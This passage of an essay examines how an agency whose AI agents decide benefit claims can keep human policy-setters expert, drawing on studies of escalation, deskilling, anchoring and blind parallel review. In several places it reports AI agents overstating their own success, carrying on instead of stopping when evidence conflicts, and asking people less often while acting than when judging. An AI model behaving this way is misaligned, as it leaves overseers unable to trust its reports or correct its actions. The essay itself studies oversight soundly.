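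A stricter rule is much easier to evaluate than a looser one. Policy-setters who want to lower the savings limit can check the claims they would no longer pay, because they have receipts for all of them. D'Amour saw the same imbalance while advising a company that made small loans. The company could tell from its data whether an AI system was right to reject people whom loan officers had accepted, but not whether it was right to accept people whom the officers had rejected. An agency that revised its policy only on such evidence would keep finding claims it had wrongly paid but never any it had wrongly refused, so its policy would probably get stricter over time without anyone intending this.

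### Using disagreement between people

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way round the problem, which works because some human decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose the agency assigns claims to its caseworkers at random. For every 100 claims, the most lenient caseworker pays 70, of which 10 turn out to be false, and a stricter colleague pays 50, of which 6 are false. To test an AI system, the agency asks it to pick out the 20 most doubtful of the 70 claims the lenient caseworker paid. The agency has receipts for all 70, so it can check the remaining 50. If only 4 of those are false, the system has done better than the stricter caseworker while paying the same number of claims.

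When identical AI agents apply one policy to every claim, no lenient caseworker pays claims that others would refuse, so the agency doesn't see how those claims turn out. The agency could pay a random few of the claims it would otherwise refuse and see what happens, which needs no human judgement. But only 100 of the 20,000 claims refused each year because of savings involve blocked accounts, so 200 random payments would reach about one of them.

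De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using agreement between experts to make up for some of the missing outcomes. The method also requires people who decide cases, and it would not help with blocked accounts if every caseworker applied the savings limit as written, because they would all refuse and their agreement would make the refusals look right.

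Human decisions aren't a perfect standard either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses the possibility that a judge saw something that never entered the record. Similarly, a caseworker might have paid a claimant because of how frightened she sounded on the phone. Anyone comparing that decision with an AI agent's would see only that the two differed. Still, such a disagreement gives the agency a reason to look at the claim, which it wouldn't have without caseworkers.

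### Where the next policy-setters come from

The agency may not notice the problem at first, because its original policy-setters' years of casework keep the policy working well. It may then conclude that people can write good policy without deciding claims. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about industrial plants in 1983. The people monitoring automated systems at the time had once run the plants by hand, and the systems were "riding on their skills". Later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

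AccComp is a small example of the difference between losing knowledge and never fully acquiring it. One of its accountants had managed fixed assets extensively before the software arrived. Two others joined at about the time it was introduced and could handle ordinary depreciation, but never learned the subject as deeply. After seven years all three were struggling, but only the first was recovering knowledge she had once had.

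The agency could hire its next policy-setters from elsewhere if other organisations were still training people. The evidence on whether they are is worrying but incomplete. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the least exposed. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

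The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace tasks. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that entry-level vacancies on the job site Indeed were 7.5 per cent lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while senior vacancies were 14.7 per cent higher.

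Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say this discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. So the evidence is least certain for organisations like the hardship agency.

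Even if young people keep finding jobs, they may learn less in them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which novices learn by working beside experts and end up as skilled as the expert who taught them. Suppose eight novices work for two experts whose skill is 10, so all eight reach a skill of 10. Then machines take over half of the novices' tasks, and each expert needs two novices instead of four. The other four find work with experts whose skill is 6. Everyone still has a job and the economy produces more, but the next generation's average skill is 8.

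The model can also give the opposite result. If automation saves the best experts enough supervision time, they can take on more novices, and their knowledge spreads faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic version better. The agency's situation is worse than either version, because its AI agents do all the casework, so novices have no tasks to do beside an expert.

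It isn't clear what could replace this training. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineering in Korea, raises the same question about programmers whose first tasks now go to AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests that call centres could create a new career path in which junior staff start with ordinary calls, move on to specialist ones, and then evaluate the AI's work. They would practise on the AI's output instead of routine customer calls. The paper doesn't settle whether companies will pay for this or just hire fewer juniors. Someone who learns only by correcting an AI agent also needs a way to find out when their corrections are wrong.

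*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* argues that training fewer people saves money immediately, while the harm appears later. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) adds that as fewer people gain deep experience, checking each piece of AI output will become more expensive. Organisations may then check less of it, even in fields where checking works well today. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise. That spending is hard to justify to a finance department, since nothing in the system's performance suggests it is needed.

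### Early signs

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that because skill is hard to measure, managers should look at how attentive people are to their work. At AccComp, managers could have checked how often the accountants used the key that explained a figure, or whether anyone had questioned a report in the past year. They could also have asked the accountants to list everything the software did and compared the list with the manual. They would probably have found the missing allocation step years before it caused any harm.

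The hardship agency could ask its policy-setters, before they look at the log, to estimate how many claims failed last month because of the claimant's savings and to name the most common reasons for refusal. Someone whose estimates get worse every quarter is losing track of the case mix. The agency could also ask each of them to describe a recent refusal that followed the policy but seemed wrong. If nobody can, they probably haven't been reading the refusals, although the policy may be excellent.

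Another sign is that everyone takes their questions to the same colleague. AccComp relied on one accountant to keep up with the rules, which made the team look better informed than it was. The agency could find out how much it depends on such a person by having them take a month's holiday and listing the questions nobody else can answer.

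## Are the cases that AI passes up to people enough?

The hardship agency could keep its five policy-setters in touch with claims by telling the AI agents to escalate any claim they are unsure about, which the policy-setters would then decide. At best, the agents would decide only the easy claims, from which people had little left to learn, and people would spend all their casework time on the difficult ones.

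### Why specialists might stay expert

The economist Luis Garicano gave this idea a mathematical form in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, a firm's work produces both common and rare problems. Learning to solve a kind of problem takes time, and so does helping a colleague who hasn't learned. The most efficient arrangement is for most workers to learn the common kinds and pass the rest to a few specialists, who learn the rarer ones.

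Suppose that before the AI agents arrived, it took two days to learn how to handle blocked accounts. Training all forty caseworkers would have taken 80 days, for 100 claims a year. Passing those claims to one specialist who spent half an hour on each would have taken two days of training and about seven days of the specialist's time a year. For routine rent claims, training every caseworker makes more sense. If the agency gets 100,000 of them a year, passing them on would take 50,000 hours at half an hour each.

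The specialist would also see 100 blocked accounts a year instead of two or three. The model leaves out forgetting, but if Bainbridge is right that people retain what they use often, specialists should stay expert in rare problems as long as those problems reach them. This seems to hold whether the workers below them are people or AI agents.

*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveyed research that used such models and found that early empirical studies had confirmed many of the models' main predictions. But the research dealt with subjects such as wage inequality, the growth of firms and offshoring, so it provides little evidence on whether specialists keep their skill.

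A worker in Garicano's model always recognises a problem she can't solve and passes it on, but an AI agent may decide a claim wrongly without any sign of doubt. Specialists in the model also learn nothing about common problems, because those problems never reach them and the learning would be wasted. That makes sense for someone whose job is to solve rare problems, but a policy-setter writes the rules for all 200,000 claims.

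### What 6,000 escalated claims would teach

Suppose the agents escalate 3 per cent of claims. That is 6,000 a year, or 1,200 for each policy-setter. They would decide five or six claims a working day, compared with more than twenty when they were caseworkers, so they could spend much longer on each. This would give them a good deal of practice at difficult judgements, and they would learn from it if the agency also told them how the claims turned out.

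Policy-setters who see only escalated claims would learn much less about the case mix. If suspected fraud makes up 30 per cent of escalated claims but 2 per cent of all claims, they will think it is 15 times as common as it is. They might then demand extra documents from all 200,000 claimants, including the 196,000 whom nobody suspects.

The agency can correct this mistake because its agents label claims as suspected fraud, and a monthly table of those labels would show the true figure. But someone who spends a third of the week reading forged bank statements might not fully believe the table, since a warning only partly corrects the influence of vivid cases.

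Blocked accounts are harder to correct for. If the agents escalate only five of the 100, each policy-setter will see about one a year, less than half as many as they saw as caseworkers. Because five a year would seem few enough to handle by hand, the policy-setters would grant each one as an exception and leave the savings limit unchanged, while the agents refused the other 95.

The monthly table wouldn't help, because it would count those 95 as ordinary savings refusals. The policy-setters could work out the total from the five they had seen only if they knew that the agents escalate one blocked account in twenty, and they would have to find the other 95 to learn that rate.

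### Why a clear rule produces few escalations

An AI agent that escalates when it is unsure will catch many of the hard cases where the rule is unclear. A claim involving a blocked account is also a hard case, but the savings limit is clear about blocked accounts, so the agent has nothing to be unsure about and escalates few of these claims.

Recent tests suggest that language models follow clear rules closely. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models written policies that settled whether they should act or ask a person first. The models scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent, and in their only six mistakes, they asked when the rules didn't require it. At the hardship agency, an agent this reliable would refuse nearly every blocked account without asking a person.

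The models did respond to context when a user's instruction left the matter open. All ten models in the main study were less likely to go ahead with an action if it was irreversible. So a vaguer policy might lead to more escalations of the right kind, though probably also to more inconsistent decisions.

### Difficult claims without the easy ones

Even if the right claims reached the policy-setters, they might decide those claims less well than they used to. Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Engineers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with a set of tasks that nobody designed to be learnable. Someone judging whether a bank statement is suspicious needs to know what ordinary bank statements look like, and policy-setters used to learn that from the easy claims.

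Bainbridge also accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience from them. The policy-setters, who each decide 1,200 claims a year, may be in that position. But if better agents cut escalations from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, which the agency would probably welcome as progress, each policy-setter would decide only 120 claims a year, about one every two days.

Lisanne Bainbridge observed in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees the problem growing until the system can no longer cope. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A wrongful refusal that follows the policy is hard to notice because the system appears to be working.

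Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They warn that as agents take over most routine work, people will remain accountable for the results but lose the hands-on experience they need to fix problems.

The three Google DeepMind researchers suggest that a system for assigning tasks should occasionally give people work that an AI agent would otherwise do, just to maintain their skills. They also suggest having experts write down their reasons for a decision or list the ways it might go wrong. For junior staff, they propose a system that tracks each person's progress, assigns tasks slightly beyond their current ability, and gradually withdraws the AI's help. At the hardship agency, escalated claims alone would be strange training for a new policy-setter, since the first claim they ever saw might be a disputed fraud case.

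The paper doesn't test these proposals. It describes how people who are asked to check things too often get used to the requests and approve them without thinking, which doctors and engineers call alarm fatigue. Yan's participants may have done this when they approved most of the overreaching actions that went through. So an agency can't make up for poorly chosen escalations just by asking for more of them.

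### When an AI agent should escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when an AI agent should hand over a decision. Suppose a person's time on an escalated claim costs £20 and a wrong decision costs £400. If the agent has a probability p of being right, deciding the claim itself will cost (1 − p) × £400 on average. It should escalate when this is more than £20, which happens when p is below 0.95. In general, it should escalate when:

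p < 1 − (cost of a person's time ÷ cost of a wrong decision)

The formula treats the person's time only as a cost. If deciding the claim also taught a policy-setter something worth £8 to the agency, the net cost would be £12 and the threshold would rise to 0.97. An agency that wants to preserve case knowledge therefore has a reason to escalate more claims than the formula implies. Even at that threshold, policy-setters wouldn't see a blocked account that the agent was 99 per cent sure it should refuse.

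The researchers then tested eight language models on records of real human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, abusive comments and films. They gave each model the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on similar cases. The model made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

The models' thresholds for escalating cases differed widely. GPT-5-mini began escalating most of its cases only when the accuracy figure fell to about 53 per cent, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, did so at about 91 per cent. If the hardship agency changed its model, the policy-setters might see several times as many claims, or a fraction as many, even though the claimants were the same. They could easily mistake this for a change in the mix of claims.

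DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by leaving out the accuracy figure. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Most are small models that newer ones have overtaken, so the exact numbers matter less than the differences between them.

Telling GPT-5-mini what a mistake cost and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct choices from 65 to 87 per cent. A small model trained to compare the expected costs step by step chose correctly almost every time, even on film choices, which it had not seen in training.

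But the trained model was given the accuracy figure, and without it the share fell to about 84 per cent. The hardship agency would have to calculate such a figure from its own records. In those records, refusals for excess savings would look almost always right, because nobody marked the refusals over blocked accounts as mistakes. A model that followed the formula perfectly would still refuse applicants whose accounts were blocked.

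### Stopping when something is wrong

An agent may also carry on when the information in front of it gives it a reason to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task, but a single change to the other gives it a reason to refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on an approved 2024 document, but the official register lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

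Across 17 models, agents did the right thing on 81 per cent of the tasks they should have completed and 59 per cent of the tasks they should have stopped. The best model got both tasks in a pair right 59.5 per cent of the time. Tasks with conflicting evidence were the hardest, and models got both right in only 28 per cent of those pairs on average. Cases involving blocked accounts look similar, because the bank statement shows savings but the claimant's letter says she can't touch them.

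In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. When agents failed to stop in these tasks, they had already received the crucial information 74 per cent of the time. The newer Claude and Gemini models in the study were better at stopping than older ones, but the newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks and worse at stopping. Models released since may do better, though the study gives little reason to assume that stopping improves automatically as models improve.

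The researchers could score these choices because they had planted the reason to stop. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a similar design, in which people remove three to five key facts from each task and give the agent a way to ask for them. An agency could test its own agents by mixing invented claims with real ones and counting how many of the invented ones the agents escalate, but this would work only for kinds of claim that someone at the agency already knows about.

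An agency should also test its agents while they are working. Pochampally showed ten models proposed actions and asked whether to go ahead, then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out. Every model asked the user less often when it was doing the task. One Gemini model asked in 47.5 per cent of situations when judging a proposed action, but in 4.2 per cent when doing the task itself. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, an agency that showed its agents old claims and asked which they would escalate might greatly overestimate how many they would escalate in practice.

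### Mistakes made with confidence

People who check only the cases where an AI system has low confidence will find some of its mistakes, but not most of them. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) examines models that classify a text as positive or negative about someone it mentions. On one set of texts, 13 per cent of all answers were wrong, compared with 42 per cent of the least confident tenth.

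The tenth of answers in which the model had least confidence is an efficient place to look for mistakes, because its error rate is 3.2 times the average. But it contains only about a third of all mistakes. On a second set of texts, the same calculation gives 44 per cent. At the hardship agency, even if escalated claims were five times as likely as average to go wrong, the 3 per cent of claims that are escalated would contain only 15 per cent of the mistakes.

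Passing more cases to people catches more mistakes, but it soon requires a lot of staff. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), two language models passed on between 41 and 49 per cent of cases, which caught about 68 per cent of the mistakes they would have made. A more cautious method caught about 87 per cent but left the models deciding only about 21 per cent of cases. If the hardship agency used that method with the same results, people would have to decide 158,000 claims, enough work for 32 of the original forty caseworkers.

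Agents can badly misjudge their own chances of success, even on whole projects. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted a 77 per cent success rate.

The best results come from systems built for a narrower job. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that talks to customers, works out what is wrong and sends them to the right place. It handed people more than 90 per cent of the cases it should have, and more than 90 per cent of its handovers were correct. Specialists in the business had advised on its logic and helped to test it, so people with case knowledge had already decided which kinds of customer needed a person. The agent had to recognise those kinds, not discover new ones.

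### The state in which a case arrives

A policy-setter may also learn less from an escalated case than from one they have handled from the start. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard queries, which made up less than a tenth of all chats, and handled the other chats themselves. A control group handled all chats without the agent.

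When the software escalated a chat because the problem was beyond the AI agent, workers generally rescued it, and service quality held up. They did much worse when it escalated a chat because the customer had become frustrated, sending fewer messages, looking for less information and offering fewer solutions. When workers stepped in earlier on their own judgement, they kept up more of their effort. They earned the same for these chats whether the AI agent or a person had handled them, which may be partly why they gave up on the difficult ones.

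A woman with a blocked account might send the agency the same letter three times before her claim reaches a policy-setter. By then it may look like a dispute with an angry claimant, and the policy-setter may settle it without asking what is wrong with the savings limit.

Wang and colleagues also found that the supervising workers gave more attention to the chats they handled themselves. The researchers suggest that workers who only supervise could lose skills over time, though their 17-day experiment was too short to test this. The workers in the study still decided the great majority of cases, unlike the hardship agency's policy-setters.

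### Making escalation more useful

The agency could improve matters by having its agents escalate any refusal that follows the rule but seems to defeat its purpose, as well as the cases they are unsure about. The policy would have to state the purpose of each rule. Current models can probably recognise that someone locked out of a joint account has no other means, but none of these studies tests whether they would do so reliably across thousands of claims.

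A second agent could also look for reasons why each refusal might be wrong. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents estimated their chances of success most accurately when asked to look for faults in the work. A second agent's check might send people some of the claims that the deciding agent was sure about, although an agent based on the same model could well miss the same things.

Escalation becomes much more useful once somebody has recognised a kind of claim. A policy-setter who sees one blocked account and realises there must be others can tell the agents to escalate every claim in which a former partner controls the money. If the agents were as reliable as the customer service agent, the policy-setters would see at least 90 blocked accounts a year instead of five. They could then count them, decide some, and work out whether the savings limit needs an exception. One escalated case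 can be enough to start this if it reaches someone who knows enough about ordinary claims to see why it matters.

None of these changes would show policy-setters the ordinary claims, or the mistakes that neither agent had any reason to question. Policy-setters would see those only by looking at claims that nobody had escalated.

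## Does deciding a sample of cases in parallel work?

The simplest way to show policy-setters the claims that nobody escalates is to have them decide claims picked at random. These would be parallel decisions, meaning that the AI also decides each claim and the person doesn't see its answer first. Deciding 500 claims a year this way would take each of the hardship agency's five policy-setters about a tenth of their time, since caseworkers used to decide 5,000 a year each.

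### The procedure

A round of parallel decisions at the agency could work like this:

1. The agency draws claims at random from everything that arrived last month. It hides the AI agent's decision, its reasons and any label such as "savings above limit".
2. A policy-setter reads each file and records what the policy requires, what she thinks the agency ought to do, and why.
3. A colleague compares her answers with the AI agent's.
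4. The five policy-setters discuss each disagreement and decide whether the person, the AI agent or the rule was wrong.
5. If the rule was wrong, they rewrite it.
6. The AI agents decide last year's claims again under the new rule, and the policy-setters read a sample of the decisions that changed.

Suppose a policy-setter would pay a claim that the AI agent refused. She may have forgotten that the savings limit fell last spring, or the AI agent may have counted a student loan as savings. Or both may have made a reasonable guess because the policy doesn't say whether money put aside for a funeral counts, in which case the policy needs to be clarified.

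Blocked accounts would not produce a disagreement of this kind. The savings limit is clear, so a careful policy-setter who records only what the policy requires will refuse the claim, as the AI agent did, and nobody will discuss it. She therefore has to record what the agency ought to do as well. When her two answers differ, the five should discuss the claim, even though she and the AI agent agree on what the policy requires.

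The last step protects against writing a rule around one vivid case. An agency could hardly do it before, because forty caseworkers could not decide 200,000 old claims again to test a draft, but AI agents can. If the policy-setters decided to ignore all savings in joint accounts, the new decisions would include thousands of couples who share an account and can both use it, and the mistake would be obvious before the rule took effect.

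The test is limited because the old claimants were writing under the old rule. They had no reason to say falsely that a former partner controlled the money, since saying so made no difference. If a new rule would tempt 1,000 people a year to say it, last year's files won't show those false claims. Some files will also lack facts needed to apply a new rule, such as who can withdraw money from the account, because nobody used to ask.

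### Checking the AI and teaching the person

An agency might want parallel decisions to check its AI agents or to teach its policy-setters, and these aims call for different arrangements. Checking requires reliable human answers, which anyone with good judgement can supply, and it measures how often the AI is right. Teaching works only if the policy-setters decide the cases themselves, and they learn as much from their own mistakes as from the AI's.

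Suppose the AI agents misapply the policy in 1 per cent of claims and the policy-setters in 5 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2,500 parallel decisions will produce about 148 disagreements, and the person will be wrong in about 124 of them. This is an inefficient way to check the AI agents, since about five-sixths of the discussion will be about human mistakes. But the policy-setters will get about 124 corrections, which is more feedback than caseworkers used to get.

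As AI agents become more accurate, there is less reason to check them by deciding a sample of cases in parallel, but about as much reason to use the procedure to teach people. An agency that thinks of the procedure only as a check will probably stop too soon.

Policy-setters also learn from a random sample what ordinary claims look like, which they can't learn from escalated cases. If suspected fraud makes up 2 per cent of all claims, a policy-setter will see about ten such claims in her 500, along with some 50 refusals for excess savings and many routine rent claims. The five together would see about 50 suspected frauds, enough to estimate that the true share is between roughly 1.5 and 2.5 per cent.

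### Why the AI's answer has to stay hidden

Experiments on anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgments too close to an answer they have already seen, suggest that showing policy-setters each decision and asking whether they agree would spoil the comparison. It would, however, be quicker and more convenient than hiding the decision until they have reached their own.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 312 people saw a number either before or after the information they needed to make an estimate. Their estimates shifted further toward the number when it came first. For a true value of 100 and a number of 40, the results would correspond to an average estimate of about 71 when the number came first and about 81 when it came last.

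Reading order may matter more for an AI's opinion than for other people's opinions. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary and reviews by other users. The summary influenced their ratings more when they read it before the reviews, but the reviews had the same influence either way. This comparison was an exploratory follow-up, so it deserves less weight than the main result, that people's views matched what they had read more closely when the AI summary came first.

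*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that professionals assessing pathology images with an AI system shifted their answers towards its output, whether this improved or worsened their independent assessment. The effect appeared to be stronger under time pressure, which matters to anyone planning to fit parallel decisions into a busy week.

Several experiments have compared people who judge first with people who see the AI's answer first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to reopen it, so the agency should make the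 discussion of disagreements compulsory.

The benefit of judging first is clearest when the AI is wrong. In both experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people gave verdicts based on testimony, and their verdicts fitted the testimony better when they gave them before, rather than after, seeing an incorrect AI assessment. Seeing a correct assessment first seemed to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second, which had more participants and a finer scale.

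The newest experiment has the same pattern. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to treat the silence as a lack of engagement and call on pupils at random.

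A panel of experts had chosen the best plan and reason for each scenario. When the AI's advice was misleading, trainees who had recorded their own judgement first chose the right plan and reason 53.5 per cent of the time, against 37.3 per cent for those who saw the advice first. They adopted the misleading advice in full in 25.8 per cent of cases, against 46.8 per cent for the other group. When the advice was good, the two groups scored 65.2 and 66.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

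Even when trainees judged first, misleading advice led them to change a right answer to a wrong one in about one case in ten. The agency should therefore keep each policy-setter's first answer on record, even if she changes it after the discussion.

Dong Yan wrote the misleading advice to be plausible and used it for half the scenarios, so the gap between the groups doesn't show what would happen with an ordinary mix of AI decisions. The trainees were also beginners. But if the same rates applied at the agency, policy-setters who judged first would reach the right answer on about 54 of every 100 wrong decisions in the sample, and those who saw the decision first would do so on about 37. An agency using the quicker method would overestimate the accuracy of its AI agents.

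These experiments are good evidence for hiding an AI's answer from the person checking it. They are only indirect evidence that policy-setters learn more by deciding cases without seeing that answer, because participants were never asked to write a rule afterwards. Policy-setters seem likely to learn more this way, since a person who starts from the AI's answer has less reason to work out her own.

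### How many claims are enough?

The chance that a random sample includes at least one claim of a particular kind is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of claims of that kind and n is the number drawn. Each draw misses the kind with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Blocked accounts are one claim in 2,000, so p is 0.0005. For one policy-setter with 500 claims, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9995^500, or about 22 per cent.

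If the five policy-setters each decide 500 different claims, the chance that at least one of them sees a blocked account is about 71 per cent. If they all decide the same 500, which would let them compare their judgements, the chance stays at 22 per cent. The agency could have everyone decide the same 50 claims and divide the rest.

| Where the claims come from | Share with blocked accounts | Claims drawn | Chance of at least one |
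|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 22% |
| All claims | 1 in 2,000 | 2,500 | 71% |
| All claims | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 95% |
| All refusals | 1 in 800 | 2,400 | 95% |
| Refusals for excess savings | 1 in 200 | 600 | 95% |
| 4,000 claims picked out by a screen | 1 in 50 | 150 | 95% |

Deciding 6,000 claims would take each policy-setter about a quarter of the year, which few agencies would pay for. Sampling only refusals would reduce the number to 2,400, because the agency refuses 80,000 claims a year and all 100 blocked accounts are among them. But the policy-setters would then see no wrongly paid claims, and would think the case mix worse than it is.

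Sampling only refusals for excess savings takes even fewer cases, and it doesn't require anyone to know about blocked accounts beforehand. But the agency has other grounds for refusal, and each may have its own rare kind of claim that the rule treats badly. Sampling 600 claims from each of ten grounds brings the total back to 6,000.

Screening the claims before sampling looks like the most efficient approach. A second AI agent could read every claim and pick out 4,000 in which the claimant's letter mentions a circumstance that the policy doesn't cover. If 80 of the 100 blocked accounts are in that group, a random sample of 150 from it has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

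The policy-setters will not find the other 20, however many claims they draw from the group. Those 20 may also differ from the 80. If some claimants are too frightened of a former partner to mention him in a letter, the screen will miss them, and the policy-setters will learn about blocked accounts only from people who explain themselves well. Drawing another 500 claims from the 196,000 that the screen passed over would give only a 5 per cent chance of finding one of the 20. It would still be worth doing, to test whether the screen is missing other kinds of claim, including common ones.

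The formula also holds only if a policy-setter recognises a blocked account when she sees one. If she notices only half the time that the claimant can't reach the money, the chance for 2,500 claims falls from 71 to about 46 per cent. Policy-setters who have never done casework are more likely to miss it, so they will learn the least from a given number of parallel decisions, even though they need them most.

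A kind of claim that never appears in a sample of 2,500 could still plausibly make up about 3 in 2,500 claims, or 240 a year. But if even one example appears, the agency can have its AI agents search the log for others, which will give a much better count than the sample could.

### What existing schemes have found

Breast screening is the closest example of the procedure, with a second person in place of the AI. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed data on 1.1 million women in England in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021). Two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. At some centres the computer hides the first reader's decision from the second.

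Seeing the first reader's decision affected second readers' judgement only when the first reader had recalled the woman. At a woman's first screening, second readers agreed to the recall 74.7 per cent of the time when they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8 per cent when the computer hid it. Copying a recall also means that a third reader never looks at it.

Where the computer hid the first reader's decision from the second reader, 22.1 per cent of recalled women turned out to have cancer, against 20.6 per cent elsewhere, and both groups of centres found about the same share of cancers. But the researchers did not assign centres to either method. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader worked blind, although a first reader has no earlier decision to copy. Those centres may have differed in other ways, such as having more experienced readers, or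 first readers may decide differently when they know that a colleague will see their answer.

Five percentage points is modest compared with the 16 that Dong Yan found. The English readers each examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and that experience may make them harder to influence. The agency's next policy-setters, who will never have decided a claim, may be more like the trainee teachers.

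Independent second judgements can catch serious problems that the first judgement missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two readers independently examined 99,013 screening mammograms. Among the women the first readers recalled, 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women, and 82 of them, about one in seven, had cancer. The rest of these additional recalls were unnecessary.

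Blinding also has to be hard to undo. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, reporting systems in the UK let second readers unblind themselves, and European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding. The agency's software could withhold the AI agent's decision until the policy-setter has recorded hers.

The US food-aid programme, SNAP, runs a much larger review of decisions about benefits. Each month the states check a selection of household files, about 50,000 a year in all, for payments that were too high or too low, according to FOX 5 NY's report on the 2025 error rates. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then reviews about half of those again. Grocery Dive, a trade news site, reports that the national error rate was 10.62 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year and that all but ten states were above 6 per cent.

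According to USDA, states at or above 6 per cent on these figures must give the department a plan to correct the causes, and will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of their benefits, in most cases as early as October 2027. The reviews therefore have a secure place in state budgets, which a scheme for teaching policy-setters would lack.

They may teach policy-setters little, though. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* from a briefing on the system criticises the department for limiting how far a state's reviewers can work with its policy team, which makes states slow to act on the causes of their errors. Separating the two protects the independence reviewers need to serve as a check, but it keeps what they learn from the people who write the rules. Gaube and colleagues' example of how a hospital might organise oversight includes channels of communication between front-line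 and senior staff.

Each state samples about 1,000 cases a year. If one case in 2,000 involved something like a blocked account, a state would have a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The national sample would contain about 25, scattered across some 50 states, and most reviewers who saw one would think it an oddity. Reviewers also check whether the payment was correct under the rules, so they would count a refusal that followed a bad rule as correct.

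A scheme for content rules that OpenAI described in 2023 is closer to what the hardship agency needs, because it aims to improve the rules themselves. Experts who write a content policy label a small set of examples, and a language model labels the same examples from the written policy without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then examine the disagreements, ask the model for its reasons, clarify the policy and repeat the process. OpenAI said this could cut the time for a revision from months to hours.

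This is almost the whole procedure, except that the experts choose the examples instead of drawing them at random. Their set will include a case like the blocked account only if one of them has already thought of it. The method is therefore good at finding ambiguous wording but often misses kinds of case that nobody has imagined, which a random draw would sometimes turn up.

### Review that shrinks: prescribing in Utah

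In October 2026, Utah began a year-long pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reported that physicians would oversee the system in three stages. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews the day's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

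ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the company's account, which differs in some details. In that account, two physicians review each of the first prescriptions and, in the last stage, a monthly sample of 10 per cent plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. The system can move to the next stage only if it reaches 95 per cent agreement with physicians and causes no serious harm, and the state approves in writing.

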